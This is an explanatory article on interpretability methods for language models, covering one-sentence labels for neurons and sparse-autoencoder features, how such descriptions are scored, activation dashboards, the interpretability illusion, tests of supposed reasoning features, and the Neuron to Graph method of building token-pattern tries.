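# Ways to describe neural network components beyond a one-sentence label

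## Network components, activations and one-sentence labels

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, contains hundreds of thousands of small parts or more, whose behaviour was learned in training rather than designed individually. One way to study such a model is to describe what each part does, usually with a label, which is a short prose description such as "days of the week". Labels are quick to produce and anyone can read them, but they are imprecise, and several groups have measured how imprecise. Researchers have therefore tried other formats, including displays of marked text, graphs of token patterns, decision trees, logical formulas and short computer programs.

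### Tokens, neurons, attention heads and features

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector. Each layer of the model updates these vectors, and the model uses the result to predict the next token.

Neurons and attention heads make most of the changes to a token's vector. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, passes it through a fixed nonlinear function and outputs one number, its activation. It fires on a token when its activation passes a stated threshold. An attention head moves information between tokens by giving each earlier token a weight and adding a weighted mix of their contents to the current token's vector. A neuron therefore has one activation for each token in a passage, but a head has no such single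 number. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) presents a framework for scoring descriptions that covers only components with a single-number activation, so it excludes heads. Anyone who describes a head must first choose what to describe, for instance which earlier token receives most of the weight.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give this as a reason for the interest in sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that learns to rebuild the model's vectors from a large dictionary of directions. Its encoder computes one number for every dictionary entry and, in a common version, keeps only the K largest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by its direction and adds up the results, and training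 pushes this sum towards the original vector. Each direction is called a feature, and its number is the feature's activation on a given token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, worked with dictionaries of 16,000 and 131,000 features, of which a few dozen were typically active per token. They found that labels fitted these features clearly better than they fitted neurons.

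### How a language model writes a label

People once labelled components by hand. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to label each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), most later work builds on their procedure.

To label a component, researchers run the model over a large body of text, record the component's activation on every token and pick out activating examples, which are passages on which the component fires. A second language model, the explainer, receives these passages and describes what they have in common. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes 64-token fragments from 50,000 lines of web text, rescales the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10, finds the 20 fragments with the strongest activations and shows five of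 them to GPT-4. Paulo and colleagues show their explainer 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the firing tokens between delimiters and their activation strengths listed underneath. They instruct it to write a short description and not to list alternatives. At their prices, a million labels cost about $200. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines up to ten of the strongest examples with five from each quarter of the activation range, and instructs the explainer to write exactly one sentence.

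A label depends a lot on which examples the explainer sees. For one feature, Paulo and colleagues got a label about buffers, things that separate or shield, when the explainer saw only the strongest examples. Examples from the whole range produced a broader label that also covered "buff" and "Buffy". A second model judged marked tokens correctly 95% of the time with the broader label, against 80% with the narrow one. For another feature, the strongest examples worked better. They were all about food, while the broad sample led the explainer to a vague label about prepositions and articles that scored barely above chance.

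Bills and colleagues also introduced the usual way to check a label, called simulation. A model given only the label predicts the component's activation on each token of test passages, and the label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. OpenAI, where they did the work, reported that over 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of labels scored poorly.

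### A description as a predictor of activations

A description in any format amounts to a prediction of whether the component fires on each token of a text, and perhaps how strongly. Simulation relies on this, because each prediction can be checked and the errors counted. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the component as a function from inputs to activations, and a good description as an approximation of that function that a human can understand.

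As an example, an invented feature fires on "p.m." when a clock time comes just before it. In "7:30 p.m.", it fires on "p.m." but not on "7:30", and it does not fire on "p.m." in "the p.m. shift". It counts as firing when its activation is above 2. Suppose an explainer has seen a few theatre listings and produced the label "evening clock times". The table shows the results of testing this label on ten tokens from a poster, with each clock time and each "p.m." counted as one token (real tokenizers often split them). The test assumes a reader applies the label to both halves of an expression like "6:30 p.m."

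| Token | Activation | Fires? | Label predicts firing? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matinee | 0 | no | no | correct |
| 1:00 | 0 | no | no | correct |
| p.m. | 6 | yes | no | miss |
| concerts | 0 | no | no | correct |
| 6:30 | 0 | no | yes | false alarm |
| p.m. | 8 | yes | yes | hit |
| and | 0 | no | no | correct |
| 9:00 | 0 | no | yes | false alarm |
| p.m. | 10 | yes | yes | hit |
| nightly | 1 | no | no | correct |

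There are two hits, two false alarms and one miss.

- **Precision** is the share of predicted firings that are real: 2 of 4, or 0.50.
- **Recall** is the share of real firings that the label predicts: 2 of 3, or 0.67.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.50 × 0.67 / (0.50 + 0.67), or 0.57.
- **Intersection over union (IoU)** divides the hits by all tokens where the label predicts firing, the feature fires, or both: 2 of 5, or 0.40.

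F1 and IoU always put two descriptions in the same order, since F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

When a description predicts sizes as well, R² measures the fit. Write a for the real activation, â for the predicted one and ā for the mean of the real activations. Then

R² = 1 − Σ(a − â)² / Σ(a − ā)².

R² is 1 for a perfect description and 0 for guessing the mean everywhere. Suppose the label "evening clock times" predicts an activation of 8 wherever it applies and 0 elsewhere. Its squared errors on the poster add up to 36 + 64 + 64 + 4 + 1 = 169. The squared distances of the activations from their mean of 2.5 add up to 138.5, so R² is 1 − 169/138.5, or −0.22, which is worse than guessing the mean every time. The correlation that simulation uses is 0.44 for the same predictions. As Chen (2026) explains in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, multiplying all predictions by a positive number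 or adding a constant to them leaves the correlation unchanged, so it does not penalise predictions of the wrong size as R² does.

Neither precision nor recall is safe to use alone. Oikarinen and colleagues give an example with six pictures of animals and a neuron that fires on the dogs and the cat but not on the bear, the monkey or the flamingo. The correct description is "pet", but "animal" also has perfect recall and "dog" also has perfect precision. Of these three measures, only IoU scores "pet" above both. They then tested 18 measures by randomly deleting half of a correct description's positive predictions, or by adding as many false ones. F1, IoU, ordinary correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve reliably detected both kinds of error. The others failed or gave unclear results, mostly because they work poorly on components that rarely fire.

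A better description of the invented feature, "'p.m.' just after a clock time", scores 1 on all four yes-or-no measures. Plain "p.m." also scores 1 on all four, because the poster contains no phrase like "the p.m. shift", where "p.m." doesn't follow a clock time. A test can only catch a description's errors if its text includes cases where the description is wrong.

### An audit of GPT-4's labels

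Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) showed soon afterwards, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, that the scores from 2023 had the same weakness. They sampled 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 in GPT-2 XL whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. These 1,700 labels were the best available, about the top 0.6%.

For each label they built two sets of test sentences. To find false alarms, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that the label covers and put each into a sentence. To find misses, they searched a large corpus for token sequences on which the neuron fires and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covers them. They then checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% valid and threw out the wrong or ambiguous ones. They counted any activation above zero as firing.

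Average precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. Labels that Huang and colleagues had paired with random neurons got an F1 of zero, so GPT-4's labels were informative. But among the 300 neurons, the original simulation score did not predict which labels were good, since its correlation with F1 was −0.1.

A neuron labelled "days of the week" also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it failed to fire on some days of the week without "on" before them. The neuron apparently responded to a construction, and the label covered only the words that appear in it most often. Another neuron, labelled as responding to small or minor changes, reacted about as strongly to big ones.

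Labels like these could score 0.8 because the simulation score used ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" and a label that reads "year 2000 and 2001". If a share p of all passages contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or about 5p when p is small. For p = 0.1%, that is about 0.5%, so the false half of the label would almost always go unnoticed. Oikarinen and colleagues later confirmed more generally that correlation no longer detects when a description is too broad if half the sample consists of the strongest activations.

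Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labelled neurons affect the model's output. GPT-2 XL correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons represent the year, giving them the values they had for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most such tasks, neurons picked by their labels changed the output about as often as neurons picked at random. Neurons picked by number-related labels did somewhat better than random.

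These figures are dated and cover only the neurons of one old model. Half of each test came from the label's own vocabulary, so precision on ordinary text would differ from 0.64. The threshold of zero also lowers recall, because it counts even faint activity as a firing that the label should explain. However, the audit covered only the highest-scoring labels, and the average label was presumably worse.

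### Why a sentence makes a poor predictor

Some of these errors come from careless labelling, and better explainers can reduce them. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature labelled as relating to web development instructions on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature, but texts written to fit a narrower description, which named the programming language Dart, activated it strongly.

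Labels can also be ambiguous because they are written in prose. More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contain the words "related to", and Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or the ingredients of pizza. They find the same problem in labels of the form "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leave it unclear whether a question mark counts. Predictions about these cases can't be tested until someone decides what the label covers.

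A label also rarely comes with a threshold for what counts as firing. On the poster, lowering the threshold from 2 to 0 makes "nightly" count as a firing and cuts the same label's recall from 0.67 to 0.50.

One behaviour can also be phrased in many ways. "PM times" and "the afternoon marker after an hour" might both describe the invented feature, but no mechanical comparison will show that they agree. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much such rewording affects scores. They paraphrased labels, scored them again and computed the fraction of the variation in scores that reflected stable differences between features. In detection, where a model decides whether a whole passage activates the feature, the fractions for two models were 0.82 and 0.93. In fuzzing, where the model judges whether marked tokens fit the label, they were only 0.24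 and 0.27.

A person or a model has to interpret a one-sentence label before it yields any predictions, and the result depends on the task they are given. Paulo and colleagues report that a label about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 in fuzzing but 0.19 in simulation, because recognising a marked link was easier than deciding which part of the link activates the component. A high score may not even require reading the label. In stored fuzzing tests from Neuronpedia, Chen found that the token with the strongest activation was nearly always in the middle of the passage. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on activating and non-activating passages) of 0.979, against 0.838 for the language models that had the label. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the site's code, and the rule's accuracy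 drops to 0.880 if the marks in non-activating passages are placed at random instead.

Huang and colleagues considered restricting English to a fragment with fixed meanings, but they point out that readers would then need training to understand it, and prose would lose its main advantage. In that case, an existing formalism with exact rules, such as a programming language, might be better. Others have designed new notations, such as *Semantic Regexes* (2025), a structured language meant to be more consistent and concise than prose.

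## Reading displays of activating examples

The simplest alternative to a label is to read the activating examples. Several websites have a page for each component, usually called a dashboard, which shows passages with the tokens where the component fires highlighted and some statistics next to them. Unlike an explainer model, a person reading these passages doesn't have to summarize them in one sentence and can check anything that looks odd.

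Neuroscope, a website built by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, showed little more than the 20 passages of text on which each neuron was most active. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) included a browser in *Towards Monosemanticity* for looking up the features that Anthropic had found in a one-layer language model. *SAE Features*, Neuronpedia's guide to its pages, calls their layout an "Anthropic-style dashboard".

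### The panels of a dashboard

A current example is Neuronpedia's page for feature 15847 in layer 40 of Gemma-3-27B-IT, an open model from Google. The feature's label is "plotly dash code". Plotly is a software library for drawing charts, and Dash is a companion tool for putting them on web pages.

The main panel of a dashboard lists the passages with the strongest activations. For this feature, Neuronpedia ran the model on 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each, or about 122 million tokens. The prompts came from two collections of chatbot conversations, while other pages on the site use general web text or Python code. A page can only show uses of a feature that occur in the text used to build it.

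Many dashboards also show passages from lower activation ranges. One way to pick them is to divide the range from zero to the maximum into equal intervals. The other is to sort all firings by strength and divide the list into groups of equal size. Suppose 900 of a feature's 1,000 firings lie below 2 on a scale that goes up to 10. With five equal intervals, those 900 firings fill one group, and with five groups of equal size they fill four and a half. Equal intervals therefore devote more of the display to strong activations, while groups of equal size better show what a typical firing looks like.

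The activation histogram shows how many tokens activate the feature at each strength. It often shows many weak activations and a long, thin tail of stronger ones, and the top passages come from the very end of that tail. A second peak may mean that the feature responds to two different things.

The activation density is the share of tokens on which the feature fires. For the Plotly feature it is 0.008%, or roughly 10,000 of the 122 million tokens, so a few dozen passages cover less than 1% of the firings. A component of a small OpenAI model for Python code has a density of 7.216% on Neuronpedia, or about 300,000 firings in 4.2 million tokens, so the same number of passages reveals very little about it.

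Two further lists give the output tokens that the feature raises or lowers. To predict the next token, a model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It does this by taking the dot product of its final vector with an output vector for each token. The dashboard does the same with the feature's direction:

effect on token t = (output vector of t) · (direction of the feature).

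A positive value means that the feature raises the token's score when active. The calculation leaves out how the layers in between use the feature, so it is usually more reliable for features in late layers than in early ones.

The Plotly feature raises two "plotly" tokens most, one with a leading space and one without, with values of 1.13 and 1.12. Next are "mapbox" at 0.70 and "dash" at 0.69. The tokens it lowers are unrelated fragments such as "Ont" and "CUL". The raised tokens agree with the label, but this is weak confirmation because the name of the labelling method, "acts-logits", suggests that the explainer was also given those tokens.

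Readers can sometimes correct a label by looking at the tokens that the feature makes more likely to come next. Neuronpedia labels one feature in GPT-2 Small "words related to dashboards". The feature raises the probability of "boards", "board" and "cam", which suggests that it fires on the word piece "dash" and helps to complete "dashboard" or "dashcam". But a mismatch doesn't always mean that the label is wrong, because the label describes the text on which the feature fires, which can differ from the text it predicts. For example, a feature that Neuronpedia labels "percentiles and quantiles" raises the probability of "by", "EVERY" and "all".

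The similar-features panel lists features whose directions have a high cosine similarity to this feature's direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. If the Plotly feature had a close neighbour for another charting library, "charting code" would probably be too broad a guess.

Most pages also carry one or more labels, which are best treated as guesses. One feature on Neuronpedia has three labels. The first is "programming code" and the second is about the Python language. The third describes four "neurons", which fire on words ending in "-ing", medical emergencies, expressions of togetherness and terms for attributes. The explainer probably copied most of the third label from worked examples in its instructions.

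### A reading procedure

The invented feature from the previous section, which fires on "p.m." just after a clock time, can serve as an example again.

1. Read the top passages and write down a guess. They are all about concerts at 8 or 9 p.m., so the guess is "evening clock times".
2. Check the guess against the middle and low ranges. These contain matinees at 1:00 p.m., so the guess widens to "any time with p.m."
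3. Look for passages that fit the guess but do not fire. A dashboard mostly shows firings, so this means searching ordinary text for "p.m." and running the model on the results. "The p.m. shift" turns up with an activation of zero, so the clock time matters.
4. Type test sentences and change one thing at a time. Neuronpedia has a field for this on every feature's page. "Doors open at 7:30 p.m." can become "Doors open at 7:30 a.m." or "Doors open at half past seven in the evening". The last version keeps the meaning but drops the token, so an activation of zero would tie the feature to the token.

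The second step often complicates matters. Stanford NLP hosts a display with the label "instances of the word 'super' and its variations, indicative of emphasis or excellence". Six of its nine top passages contain the word, as in "super talented players". The page also shows seven groups of passages from different parts of the activation range. In one group, all five passages contain "super" or a longer word built on it, such as "Superior" in "Lake Superior". In another group, none does, and the passages cover topics such as Christopher Columbus, the languages of Macau and cacao nibs. One passage elsewhere on the page has no "super" but calls water "an extraordinary substance", so the component may respond to gushing language in general, though that wouldn't explain the passage about Macau. The page gives no activation values, so a reader can't tell whether the component fires strongly on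 the odd passages or so faintly that they hardly matter.

### The interpretability illusion

Even a clear pattern in the top passages can come from the choice of text, and a reader who sees passages from only one source may have no reason to doubt it. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in BERT, a language model from 2018, and described it in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They used the model to turn each sentence into a vector of 768 numbers and treated each number as a neuron. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 was most active on those asking what a song means. On one set of Wikipedia sentences, it was most active on historical events introduced by a date. In novels, the top sentences described people taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

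To find out how common this was, they ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections: the Quora questions, two sets from Wikipedia and the novels. They collected the ten top sentences for randomly chosen neurons and for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted sums of all the neurons, and mixed in sets of ten random sentences. Two annotators judged whether the sentences in each set shared a pattern. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or random ones.

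| Ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns usually changed with the collection, and the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. More worryingly, the top sentences for random directions looked just as meaningful as those for single neurons, even though we wouldn't expect an arbitrary mixture of neurons to represent a concept.

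Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this partly to how BERT arranges sentences. It places sentences with similar content close together, so the ten furthest out in almost any direction tend to be neighbours and have something in common. The four collections also occupy different regions of the space, and a simple classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. The furthest sentences in one collection are therefore about something different from those in another.

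Some neurons did have a more stable meaning. For each neuron, Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from band to band. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, against 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four collections, but this is still far more than chance would produce. The test used the whole activation range, and the researchers doubt that anyone could find such meanings by reading the top sentences.

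Readers also see patterns that aren't there. At least one of the two annotators found a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets. The number of patterns found per direction ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 across the six annotators. A reader can guard against this by mixing random passages in with the top ones and asking a second person to judge them all blind. These figures measure agreement between readers. They don't show whether people learn more from examples than from a good label. The user study in *Semantic Regexes* (see the section on structured languages) comes closer to testing that.

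The experiment is old and small. It predates the common use of sparse autoencoder features, and it used one vector for each sentence, whereas current dashboards show an activation for each token. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its analysis is less exposed to the illusion. It studies neurons that each promote one particular next token, and it uses passages from the Pile, a mixture of many kinds of text. Each set of top passages came from at least two parts of the Pile. The paper also notes that the illusion could return if a neuron's highest activations all occurred in one kind of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend repeating the reading on several collections of text, which still seems sensible for a dashboard that draws only on, say, chatbot conversations.

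### Features that seemed to detect reasoning

A varied collection of passages does not help a reader tell which of two things a feature responds to if the two nearly always occur together. Written-out reasoning is full of phrases like "First, I need to", so a feature that fires on such a phrase will have top passages full of reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether supposed reasoning features respond to the reasoning or to the wording.

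They chose the features much as earlier researchers had. They took 1,000 passages of step-by-step reasoning and 1,000 of ordinary text, cut each to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in every passage. For each feature, they then computed Cohen's d, the difference between the average highest activations in the two sets divided by the pooled standard deviation, and kept the 100 features with the largest d. They repeated this for 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset.

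Next, they inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens, typically three, into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features became more active. This count is generous because it includes effects as small as d = 0.2 and uses the best of eight ways to insert the tokens. Across the 14 combinations in the main experiments, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large effect (d of at least 0.8).

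For the features that this did not explain, they used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, for something like the last two steps of the reading procedure. They gave it the top passages and a list of the most activating tokens, and it produced a guess about what the feature detects. It then wrote ordinary text that fits the guess, and paraphrases of the top passages that keep the reasoning but change the wording. Ordinary text counted against the feature if it produced more than half of the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning passages, and a paraphrase counted against it if it produced less than a twentieth of that activation. Gemini 3 Pro classified none of the 248 features tested this way as a genuine reasoning feature.

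The top passages for feature 1430 in layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B-Instruct suggest the label "working through a problem", but the feature's responses to other passages don't fit it. In the top passages, the writer plans an answer about online courses, subtracts 5 from both sides of an equation and decides how to explain uses of language technology. The feature also fired strongly on descriptions of a sculpture, a large cube resting on a wide rectangle, and of a laboratory rack with test samples sorted by category. It barely reacted to a passage about cutting a pie into twelve equal pieces by halving it and then quartering it, although that passage is plainly reasoning.

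Gemini 3 Pro concluded that the feature detects technical and geometric vocabulary, such as "cube", "rectangle" and "category", along with adverbs like "accurately". None of those words appears in the three top passages that Ma and colleagues print, so a reader with only those passages would probably not have guessed this description. The evidence for the new description is weaker than the evidence against the old one. The sculpture text contains several words that might activate the feature, and finding out which ones do would take more tests that change one word at a time.

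Some of the other counterexamples are less convincing. In one of the texts that supposedly contain no reasoning for feature 14872, someone works out which board of a bookshelf goes at the bottom. Gemini 3 Pro also both wrote the tests and made the final judgement. Ma and colleagues add that a feature could respond to both the wording and the reasoning, or that reasoning could be spread over many features, and their tests rule out neither. The tests do show that top passages full of reasoning are not enough evidence to call a feature a reasoning feature.

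### What a display leaves out

A display makes no prediction about new text. Two people can read the same ten passages and make different guesses about what activates the component. Measures such as precision and recall therefore apply to a reader's written guess, or to the reader's judgements on new passages, but not to the display.

Readers also can't search a collection of displays by meaning. Neuronpedia lets users search over 50 million features and other directions in two ways. The first compares the query with the labels, so it can't find a feature that has no label. The second runs text the user types through a model and returns the features that respond most. This works without labels, but the user has to think of text that activates the feature.

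Finally, activating examples don't show what suppresses a feature. Suppose a feature fires on "bank" except when "river" came earlier in the text. Its top passages will be about money, so a reader will naturally conclude that it detects financial banks. The passages don't show that "river" switches the feature off, or that "bank" with no context would make it fire. The list of lowered tokens doesn't help, because it shows only what the feature makes less likely in the output. Finding a suppressing word takes a lucky test sentence or a method for detecting suppression, such as extracting absence rules from attention weights.

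## Building token-pattern graphs from activating examples

A dashboard reader has to guess a pattern from the top passages and then test the guess by hand. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) automated both steps with a method called N2G, which cuts similar passages down to the tokens that matter for the activation and combines them into a graph of token patterns. A program can then run the graph on any text and compare its predictions with the component's real activations.

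### From three passages to a trie

The invented feature that fires on "p.m." just after a clock time can show how this works. Suppose its highest activation on any text is 10, and N2G starts from three passages:

- "The concert starts at 8:00 p.m." (activation of 8 on "p.m.")
- "Doors open at 7:30 p.m." (activation of 10)
- "The film ends at 9:00 (p.m.)" (activation of 6)

As before, each clock time and each "p.m." counts as one token. The opening bracket is also a token, and we assume it doesn't stop the feature from firing.

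N2G first finds the token with the highest activation in each passage, which here is always "p.m." It deletes everything after that token, because the model processes text from left to right and later tokens can't affect the activation. It also deletes the earlier tokens, then puts them back one at a time, from right to left, until the activation reaches at least half of its original value. In the first passage, "p.m." alone gives 0 and "8:00 p.m." gives 7, which is more than half of the original 8, so N2G keeps only those two tokens. The second passage shrinks to "7:30 p.m.", with an activation of 9. The third needs one more token and becomes "9:00 (p.m.", with an activation of 6.

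Next, N2G finds out which of the remaining context tokens matter. It replaces each one in turn with a meaningless padding token and measures the activation again:

importance of a token = 1 − (activation with the token masked) / (original activation).

In the third passage, masking "9:00" lowers the activation from 6 to 1, so its importance is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Masking the bracket lowers the activation only to 5, so its importance is 0.17. *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), an earlier, shorter paper on the method, found that a threshold of 0.75 worked well. At that threshold, the clock time counts as important but the bracket doesn't.

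*Neuron to Graph* prints the ratio in this formula upside down, dividing the original activation by the masked one. For "9:00" that would give 1 − 6/1, or −5, and a token would pass the threshold of 0.75 only if masking it made the activation at least four times as high. But according to the explanation beside the formula, a token matters when masking it lowers the activation. The shorter, earlier paper divides the masked activation by the original, so the inverted ratio is almost certainly a misprint.

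The three passages contain only three clock times, and a graph built from them alone would miss all the others. N2G therefore hides each important context token and uses DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT, to propose likely replacements. It runs each new passage through the original model and keeps the passage if the activation on "p.m." is at least half its original value. For example, DistilBERT might propose "7:00" and "the" in place of "8:00". N2G would keep "7:00 p.m.", which has an activation of 7, and drop "the p.m.", which has an activation of 0. For simplicity, we assume that the other two passages produce no new clock times.

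Finally, N2G stores the passages in a trie, a tree in which sequences with the same beginning share a branch. It reads each passage backwards, so the firing token comes first. It keeps important tokens as they are and replaces the others with "ignore" nodes, each of which matches any single token. At the end of each path, N2G stores the activation divided by the feature's maximum, which is 10 here.

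```
p.m.
├── 8:00                  0.7
├── 7:00                  0.7
├── 7:30                  0.9
└── (any token)
    └── 9:00              0.6
```

### Running the trie on a new sentence

To predict activations, a program looks up each token of a new text at the top of the trie. If the token is there, the program works backwards through the preceding tokens, checking whether they match a branch all the way to its end. If several branches match, it predicts the highest stored value, though the shorter paper uses the longest match instead. If none matches, it predicts 0. Foote and colleagues count a value above 0.5 as firing, so the invented feature needs an activation above 5 to count, a higher threshold than the 2 used earlier.

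A fourth sentence, "At 9:00 the p.m. shift set up for shows at 7:00 p.m. and 10:15 p.m.", contains three cases worth checking.

| Tokens before "p.m." | Matching path | Prediction | Does the feature fire? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 the | any token, then 9:00 | 0.6 | no | false alarm |
| at 7:00 | 7:00 | 0.7 | yes | hit |
| and 10:15 | none | 0 | yes | miss |

Precision and recall are both 0.5. The hit depends on DistilBERT, since none of the three original passages contains "7:00". The miss occurs because the trie matches exact tokens, and it contains four clock times but not the one in the missed passage. The false alarm occurs because the ignore node that replaced a bracket also accepts "the".

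For human readers, N2G turns the trie into a drawing. It leaves out the ignore nodes, merges identical tokens at the same depth, and colours firing tokens red and context tokens blue. The drawing is easier to read but can suggest a different rule from the trie's. In this example, the drawing would connect "9:00" directly to "p.m.", but the trie's only path with "9:00" requires another token in between, so the trie doesn't fire on "9:00 p.m."

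A similar problem arises with a real neuron in layer 4 of the model that Foote and colleagues studied. It responds to "category: reptiles" when the token "idae" came earlier, as in "Gekkonidae", the scientific name for a family of geckos. The distance between the two varies, and Foote and colleagues consider it an advantage that the drawing doesn't show this. But since each ignore node matches exactly one token, the trie can only predict firing at distances that occurred in its examples. Expressing "anywhere earlier in the text" requires a different format, such as the skip-gram rules in "Extracting attention rules from the weights".

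### The test on a six-layer model

Foote and colleagues built a graph for each of the 18,432 neurons in a six-layer language model. They chose this model partly because its activation function, SoLU, discourages many neurons in a layer from firing at once, which makes each neuron more likely to respond to a single thing. Building the graphs required no calls to a large language model and took about 48 hours on one Tesla T4, a modest graphics processor, or about nine seconds per neuron.

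For each neuron, the researchers took the 20 top-activating passages from Neuroscope, each 1,024 tokens long. They built the graph from ten of them, chosen at random, and tested it on the other ten. They compared the graph with two lookup tables made from the same passages as the graph. The token lookup stores the highest activation seen on each token and ignores context. The five-token lookup also stores the highest activation, but requires the five preceding tokens to match exactly.

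| Layer | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first) | N2G | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 0 | Token lookup | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| 0 | Five-token lookup | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 5 (last) | N2G | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| 5 | Token lookup | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| 5 | Five-token lookup | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The F1 scores are averages over neurons, so they differ from the F1 computed from average precision and recall. N2G's F1 falls steadily in the layers between these two, and it is higher than that of both lookups in every layer. Its gain over the token lookup comes entirely from precision, as one would expect from adding context. Its precision is still far below the five-token lookup's, and Foote and colleagues conclude that the graphs miss some of the context that a neuron's activation depends on.

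The token lookup table is a strong baseline because many neurons respond to little more than the current token. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports that the most common type of neuron it found fires roughly when the current token is one particular word or word part. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) finds that in the largest models it studied, a substantial share of the neurons in the lower half of the network can each be explained by one to five tokens. For neurons like these, a table of tokens is a good description. Any format meant to capture context should therefore outperform the table on the same neurons, with a larger-than-average margin on neurons known to depend on context.

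Later layers are harder for N2G because their neurons respond to more abstract concepts, which many different tokens can express. For example, one graph from layer 3 needs a long, complicated set of contexts to cover software licensing. Neurons in later layers also need more preceding text on average. Foote and colleagues measured this for 100 neurons per layer by removing the preceding tokens step by step and recording how much activation was left.

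### Why these scores are generous

*Neuron to Graph* evidently reports only the scores for predicting when a neuron fires. Foote and colleagues write that they computed the scores only on the tokens that made the neuron fire, but taken literally, this would rule out false alarms, and precision would always be 1. The likely meaning is clearer from a table in the shorter paper, which gives separate scores for predicting firing and predicting silence and counts false alarms against the scores for firing.

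This is a sensible choice. Suppose a neuron fires on 20 of the 10,240 tokens in its ten test passages. A description that never predicts firing would be right on 99.8% of the tokens. In the shorter paper, which tested 50 neurons per layer, the graphs have a recall of 0.99 or 1.0 on silent tokens in every layer. But for the neuron with 20 firings, even a recall of 0.99 would allow about 100 false alarms, five times the number of real firings.

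The test text is a bigger problem because both halves come from the 20 passages in which the neuron was most active. The test is therefore weak evidence about ordinary text, where the neuron may not activate in contexts that look similar. The threshold of half the maximum also removes weaker activations, which Foote and colleagues name as a limitation. A proper test would use text in which the component activates as rarely as it normally does (see "Testing a description on held-out text and inside the network").

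The two halves can also contain nearly the same text. In layer 5, the five-token lookup has a recall of 0.26, so on average about a quarter of the firings in the test passages repeated a six-token sequence from the other half. Foote and colleagues take the rise from 0.13 in layer 0 as a sign that later neurons need longer and more specific context. The rise may also occur because the top passages for later neurons include more standard text, such as software licences, that is repeated almost verbatim in many places, which makes matching easier for a method that stores exact tokens.

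The test also doesn't show whether N2G describes neurons better than labels do. Huang and colleagues found an F1 of 0.56 for GPT-4's best labels, but they used a different model, a lower threshold and sentences written to expose errors.

### Searching and comparing graphs

Even when a graph predicts no better than a label, it can be easier to search. Searching labels by meaning requires software that recognises similar meanings, while searching graphs for a token is simple text matching. Foote and colleagues let users search by firing token, by context token or by both. With this search, they found several neurons that respond to import statements, which load extra code into a program. Two in layer 2 respond to the basic import syntax in Go and in Python, and one in layer 4 responds to imports of popular Python packages. But users have to know which tokens to search for. A search for "time"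 wouldn't find a graph that contains only "p.m." and clock times.

They also searched for graphs in which the same token appears both as context and as a firing token, and found many neurons that fire on repeated tokens. One fires on many unrelated tokens, as long as they belong to a repeated sequence such as "ab…ab". Language models use such repetitions to predict that whatever followed the first "ab" will also follow the second. The search found these neurons even though a trie cannot express "the same token as before". The trie for the "ab…ab" neuron only lists particular repetitions, so a person has to recognise the general rule, and the trie would not predict firing on a repeated token that isn't listed.

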